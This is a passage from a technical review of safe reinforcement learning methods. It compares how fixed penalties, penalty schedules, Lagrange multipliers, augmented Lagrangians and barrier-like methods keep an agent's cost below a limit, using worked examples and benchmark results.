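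The penalty per unit of cost in the original units is therefore λβ. Because β changes during training, Spoor and colleagues' best multipliers cannot be compared directly with the margin bound. Their Goal results still give a rough bound in the original units. The agent tuned for the stricter limit had a cost 16.5 below the looser limit of 25, and its return was 18 lower than that of the agent tuned for the looser limit. Dividing 18 by 16.5 gives about 1.1 units of return per unit of cost. A best λ of 1.1 on their scale would match this figure only if β were 1.

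Kwon and colleagues normalised the cost differently, dividing it by its standard deviation in each environment's training data. They still had to set the upper limit on λ separately for each environment. Scaling only the cost does not change how useful risky actions are, which also determines how large λ must be.

The form of the penalty explains more of the disagreement. In the one-state example, reward and cost already have the same scale, yet no fixed multiplier makes θ = 0.1 the unique optimum, while every κ above 1 does. Normalisation can help one κ suit several tasks, but it cannot give a fixed multiplier the wide range of correct values that κ has. An experiment could separate the two effects by running both kinds of penalty on the same tasks, with and without normalisation, and raising κ until performance failed.

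## Which methods reach the constrained solution without a large penalty?

A learned Lagrange multiplier combined with a moderate quadratic penalty can reach the constrained solution exactly without the designer knowing λ*. Most other alternatives to a large fixed κ still have a setting that must exceed an unknown value.

### Raising the penalty during training

A penalty schedule starts with a small κ and multiplies it by a constant after each update. P3O includes such a schedule, with a cap on κ. In the one-state example, where κ must exceed 1, a κ that starts at 0.5 and grows by 10% per update passes 1 at the eighth update and 20 at the 39th. The agent can practise its task before the penalty becomes severe, but the final policy depends on the cap, which still has to be chosen without knowing the threshold. With a cap of 0.8 the agent always takes the risk, and a cap of 100 brings back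 the overshoot and noise of a large fixed factor.

The increase can instead depend on the measured cost. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO* (2024), update a penalty parameter χ after each batch of data:

χ ← max(0, χ + η_χ(C(π) − d))

Here η_χ is a learning rate. If χ multiplies the excess cost in the one-state example, the agent always takes the risk while χ is below 1, so χ rises by 0.9η_χ per update. Once χ passes 1, the best policy is θ = 0.1, which makes the excess zero, so χ stops changing. This rule works without knowing the threshold in advance, but χ may stop so close to it that a noisy learner still confuses good policies with bad ones.

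P2BPO also replaces max(0, x) with a smooth function called softplus:

(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus has a slope of ½ at the limit and a smaller positive slope just inside it, so the penalty starts before the agent exceeds its limit. A larger β brings the function closer to max(0, x). If χ multiplies softplus in the one-state example, the updates settle at χ = 2 and θ = 0.1.

The published loss, however, omits χ. The slope of softplus alone never exceeds 1, so the penalty cannot outweigh a reward that rises by 1 per unit of cost. In the one-state example, the always-risky policy, θ = 1, is therefore the best policy under the published loss for every β. Dey and colleagues prove that the best value of their loss differs from the constrained optimum by at most ln(2)/β per constraint, but the always-risky policy satisfies this bound. With β = 10, it scores 0.09999, compared with 0.1 for the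 constrained optimum. The proof also bounds the difference in only one direction, so an unsafe policy could score far better than the constrained solution without violating the bound.

When Milosevic and colleagues reran P2BPO, it exceeded the cost limit of 25 on five of eight tasks, with a cost of 125 on one of them. They suggest the missing coefficient as a possible cause.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, introduced EPO, which changes the penalty's shape as well as its size. For a normalised excess x, the penalty is

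(1/µ) · (αx + (1 − α)x²)

The weight α is 1 when the excess x is at most ½, 0.5 when x is between ½ and 1, and 0 above that. Without the factor 1/µ, the penalty's slope is 1 in the first range, rises from 1 to 1.5 in the second, and is 2x in the third. The penalty therefore pulls a badly unsafe policy back harder than P3O does, but its kink at the limit still affects nearly safe policies. The designer lowers µ during training, which raises the whole penalty.

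Gao and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the penalty is exact once µ is below 1/λ*. This is the condition κ > λ*, with κ written as 1/µ. Lowering µ indefinitely would eventually satisfy it, but would also make the penalty as large as those the designer wanted to avoid.

Gao and colleagues run a version of EPO that replaces x with log(1 + e^x), which removes the kink. In the one-state example with the excess in its original units, the agent exceeds the limit if 1/µ is below 2 and never takes the risk if 1/µ is above 2.11. Only 1/µ = 2 gives θ = 0.1. They claim that this version converges to the set of safe policies, which includes θ = 0. They also adjust the factor according to the measured excess, which may reduce the unnecessary caution. When Belouadah and colleagues reran EPO with a limit of 25, its costs were between 11 and 14 on four of five running tasks, about half the limit, and close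 to 25 on four navigation tasks.

### Learning the price of the constraint

The most common adaptive method trains the policy on the Lagrangian and updates the multiplier after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(C(π) − d))

PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy with PPO and keeps raising the multiplier λ for as long as the policy breaks the limit, so no one has to choose a penalty factor above λ* in advance. But the multiplier responds only after the policy has changed, and this delay causes oscillation.

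In the one-state example, suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before each update of λ. It always takes the risk (θ = 1) when λ is below 1 and never takes it (θ = 0) when λ is above 1. Each round at θ = 1 raises λ by 0.9η_λ, and each round at θ = 0 lowers it by 0.1η_λ. Training therefore alternates between one round of always taking the risk and about nine rounds of never taking it. The average cost over these rounds is 0.1, but no single policy from the run has that cost. If the agent takes small gradient steps instead, θ and λ circle the solution without settling on it.

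*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) plots this delay for a simulated ant with a speed limit. The multiplier of a plain Lagrangian method lagged well behind the cost, so it was often too small during violations and too large afterwards. Another method, FOCOPS, caps its multiplier, which stopped the oscillation but made the constraint harder to satisfy, as one would expect if the cap were below λ*.

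Their own method, APPO, is an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For one constraint, the agent maximises

J(π) − (σ/2) · [max(0, λ/σ + C(π) − d)² − λ²/σ²]

and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + σ(C(π) − d))

APPO applies these formulas to the surrogate objective. The square has a weight of σ/2, so a quadratic weight of 5 corresponds to σ = 10. With that weight, the one-state example works out as follows:

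1. With λ = 0, the objective is θ − 5 · max(0, θ − 0.1)². The best policy is θ = 0.2, twice the limit.
2. The excess is 0.1, so the multiplier becomes 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly λ*.
3. With λ = 1, the slope of the objective is 1 − 1 − 10(θ − 0.1). It is zero at θ = 0.1, so the agent now uses exactly its allowance.

A quadratic penalty alone would need an infinite weight to reach the constrained solution. The multiplier λ shifts the quadratic so that its slope at the limit d is λ. The penalty then begins at a cost of d − λ/σ, which is below the limit. A smaller penalty weight σ also works in this example but takes longer. With σ = 1, θ is first 1, then 0.2, and reaches 0.1 after the second update.

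The quadratic term also damps the oscillation because it pushes θ back down as soon as θ exceeds 0.1, before the next change in λ.

Dai and colleagues prove that some finite value of σ exists above which APPO has the same solutions as the constrained problem. They don't give a formula for it. In the one-state example every positive σ is enough, but the two-step problem, where the agent must use the same θ for both decisions, shows why a neural network may need a larger one. There, the return is θ² and the correct multiplier is 0.2. With λ = 0.2, the augmented objective near and above the limit is

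0.01 + (1 − σ/2)(θ − 0.1)²

The constrained solution is a peak of this objective only if σ is above 2, and the alternating updates converge only if σ is above 4. With σ = 10, each update reduces the error in λ to a quarter of its previous size. With σ = 3, θ cycles forever through 0.3, 0 and 0, while λ cycles through 0, 0.6 and 0.3.

To avoid tuning σ, APPO multiplies it by a constant whenever a measure of the violation exceeds 1/σ. This rule wouldn't help in the two-step problem. With σ = 3 the measure never exceeds 0.2, which is below 1/3, so σ stays at 3 and the cycle continues. According to Dai and colleagues' analysis, the excess near the optimum is about (λ* − λ)/σ, so the test amounts to checking whether the multiplier is more than 1 away from its correct value. How large an error of 1 is depends on the units of reward and cost. As σ grows, 1/σ also shrinks towards the level of the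 sampling noise, and the published algorithm never lowers σ.

APPO thus removes the need to know λ*, but in nonconvex problems σ has an unknown threshold of its own.

CSPO separates the two parts. It updates the multiplier at its own learning rate and adds a quadratic correction only above the limit. The cost gradient is therefore multiplied by

λ + α · max(0, C(π) − d) / (‖∇C‖² + ε)

Here ‖∇C‖ is the length of the cost gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The setting α lies between 0 and 1.

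The correction shortens the delay. Suppose the agent in the one-state example always takes the risk, λ starts at 0.001, and η_λ is 0.035, as in CSPO's experiments. Each update raises λ by 0.0315. A plain Lagrangian method needs 32 updates before λ exceeds 1 and θ starts to fall. With α = 0.85, the correction contributes 0.765 from the start, so CSPO needs eight updates. The correction alone is never strong enough to reverse the agent's direction, so the multiplier is still needed.

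Belouadah and colleagues prove that one small step reduces a violation if the excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. In this example the threshold is 1.18 and the excess is at most 0.9, so the guarantee never applies. Their convergence proof also restricts λ to a fixed maximum, although the algorithm itself does not. That maximum must be at least λ* for the allowed range to include the constrained solution.

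CSPO preserves the KKT solutions of the original problem, but training may not converge to one. In the two-step problem, the quadratic correction would need a weight equivalent to σ > 2 to make the constrained solution a maximum. The correction is too weak when θ is the parameter, because α cannot exceed 1.

Belouadah and colleagues also tried setting α to the excess cost divided by the cost limit, capped at 1. This controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve returns. Starting the multiplier λ anywhere from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, but when it started at 0.1, agents used only part of the cost they were allowed and got lower returns.

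### Acting before the limit

IP3O and C3PO, both from 2025, change how the penalty behaves while the policy is still safe. IP3O replaces κ with η and smooths the kink in P3O's penalty by adding a small reward for staying below the limit, whose size is set by α.

This shape avoids the sudden jumps that a large κ causes. Where the agent settles, the curvature of the penalty is λ*/α, which does not depend on η. In the one-state example with η = 100, α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001, θ settles smoothly at 0.054. Under P3O with κ = 100, θ has about the same average but repeatedly falls almost to zero and climbs back.

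This smoothness causes the permanent bias described in the previous section, which is α · ln(η/λ*) if returns rise steadily with cost. Hazra and colleagues' proof that IP3O is exact fails for policies inside the limit because it assumes that η times the penalty function is never below λ* times the excess. With η = 2, λ* = 1, α = 0.05 and an excess of −0.01, the first quantity is −0.018, which is below the second, −0.01.

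The IP3O supplement acknowledges that the penalty limits the achievable reward, though the loss may be small in practice. With the paper's setting of η = 20, an α of 0.5 and a multiplier of 1, the agent would stay 1.5 units below a limit of 25. Overestimating λ* therefore loses little reward, but IP3O still permits violations if η is below λ*.

C3PO instead limits how much of the remaining allowance an update can use. Let b = d − C(π_k) be the allowance left under the current policy. C3PO penalises any predicted increase in cost above

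min(b, w·b)

where w is between 0 and 1. While the policy is safe, each update may use only a fraction w of what remains. In the one-state example with w = 0.05, starting from θ = 0, the agent reaches 0.005 after one update, 0.051 after 14 and 0.099 after 90. The penalty's kink moves towards the limit along with the policy, so it does not leave a permanent bias as a fixed log barrier would.

This approach imitates the central path, the sequence of solutions to a log-barrier problem as the designer gradually weakens the barrier. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck in a poor local optimum there, and that staying inside the limit longer gives it more room to find a better solution.

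Methods with an actual barrier need a safe policy to start from, but in many navigation tasks an untrained robot already exceeds the cost limit. C-TRPO, on which C3PO is based, switches to reducing cost alone whenever its policy is unsafe. IPO, which uses a log barrier, ended above the limit on eight of nine tasks when Belouadah and colleagues reran it.

C3PO can start from an unsafe policy because, when b is negative, the minimum is b and the penalty becomes the same as P3O's. But C3PO is exact only if κ exceeds the Lagrange multiplier of each update, so w does not remove the threshold on κ. The reported κ was 30 for C3PO, on a linear schedule, and 20 for P3O.

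| Method | Settings in place of a fixed κ | The unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|
| P3O with a schedule | Starting κ, growth rate, cap | Hidden in the cap |
| P2BPO | β, learning rate of χ | Learned through χ, if the loss includes it |
| EPO | Schedule for µ, weight α | Hidden in the final 1/µ |
| APPO | Starting σ and its growth rate | Learned through λ, but σ may have its own threshold |
| CSPO | α, starting λ and its learning rate | Learned through λ, but α may be too weak in nonconvex problems |
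| IP3O | η, α | Remains in η |
| C3PO | Schedule for κ, fraction w | Remains in κ |

### Fixed-penalty P3O in other groups' experiments

In other researchers' tests, P3O tends to do well on running tasks and poorly on navigation. Milosevic and colleagues trained it with its recommended settings and a cost limit of 25 on eight tasks, for 10 million steps with five seeds per task. The table gives average returns, with costs in brackets.

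| Task | P3O | C3PO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,122 (21.2) | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,210 (28.9) |
| Half-cheetah | 3,020 (27.0) | 2,458 (13.3) | 3,033 (23.2) |
| Humanoid | 5,492 (4.2) | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,814 (12.7) |
| Hopper | 1,633 (14.6) | 1,674 (9.9) | 240 (38.8) |
| Car, buttons | 0.2 (40.9) | 2.3 (53.4) | 0.3 (39.2) |
| Point robot, goals | 5.7 (17.1) | 23.8 (37.9) | 9.4 (22.5) |
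| Racing car, circle | 0.9 (13.1) | 25.9 (5.0) | 30.9 (31.7) |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.7 (14.1) | 4.5 (20.2) | 0.6 (18.2) |

In the circle task, C3PO achieved a much higher return than P3O at a lower cost, so safety did not require a return as low as P3O's. P3O's penalty was large enough to keep the cost down, but training failed to find a good policy. This is consistent with a penalty factor κ that is above the threshold and makes learning harder, although the experiment did not vary κ to confirm it.

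Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO achieves higher reward than earlier penalty methods of its kind and follows the constraints more strictly. The button and goal tasks are exceptions to the second claim, because C3PO exceeded the limit there by more than P3O did. The two methods have the same form of penalty above the limit, so C3PO's schedule for κ might explain why it failed to bring these costs down, but the moving kink does not.

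The pushing task provides little evidence about penalties. Unconstrained PPO earned only 0.9 on it, less than C3PO, so the main difficulty was probably learning to push the box at all.

Dai and colleagues had earlier compared APPO with P3O on eight tasks. Both methods kept their average cost within every limit, and APPO had a higher return on all eight. The difference was 1% for the ant but more than half of APPO's return for a car pressing buttons. In a separate test, they tuned several methods for a cost limit of 50 in the goal task, then also trained them with a limit of 25. APPO adapted without retuning, while P3O and IPO appeared to need it. The same test included APPO without its multiplier, and the results supported keeping the multiplier.

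Hazra and colleagues report that IP3O had the fewest violations overall on simulated running tasks and on a second set of tasks with balls and cars. On Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, it came slightly behind the best method. They attribute P3O's lower returns on the running tasks to the sharp change in its gradient at the limit, but they did not test that explanation separately.

### Recovery from violations

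Belouadah and colleagues measured recovery times on nine tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps each. The table gives the average number of epochs an agent took to return within the limit after exceeding it.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Point robot, buttons | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Car, goals | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Car, buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
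| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, and APPO did so on all but one, where they tied. This is good evidence that a quadratic term shortens the delay, but the term did not always reduce the number of violations. For the point robot with buttons, APPO averaged 145 violations and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 83. A method that holds its average cost close to the limit will often exceed it slightly.

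CSPO met the cost limit of 25 on all nine tasks. On the goal and button tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. On the half-cheetah, FOCOPS had a higher reward while also within the limit, 2,871 compared with CSPO's 2,008. On the hopper, CSPO had a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1. P3O with κ = 20 also met the limit, with a reward of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, and APPO had a reward of 1,230.

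### How much the rankings depend on tuning

The same algorithm can score very differently in different groups' experiments. On the point robot's goal task with a limit of 25, P3O scored 18.4 in Dai et al., 6.2 in Dey et al. and 5.7 in Milosevic et al. APPO scored 23.6 in its own paper and 23.1 when Belouadah et al. reran it, but only 6.4 in Dey et al. These differences are often larger than the gaps between methods within one paper, so a small gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

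Authors also tune their own methods. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, while P3O's κ stayed at 20 throughout. Hazra and colleagues chose a different α for each of their three single-agent benchmarks. Dey and colleagues recommend a binary search for β, although they kept each algorithm's settings the same across tasks. They trained with only three seeds. Milosevic and colleagues used one setting of C3PO for all eight tasks, which makes their comparison fairer in this respect.

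Belouadah and colleagues argue that CSPO's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian and APPO comes from scaling the correction by the cost gradient. Without that scaling CSPO resembles APPO, and with α = 0 it becomes PPO-Lagrangian. But their APPO runs used the same penalty factor, 0.2, for every task, and APPO's penalty also starts before the cost reaches the limit, while CSPO's starts at the limit. A cleaner test would run CSPO with and without the scaling and tune α equally for both.
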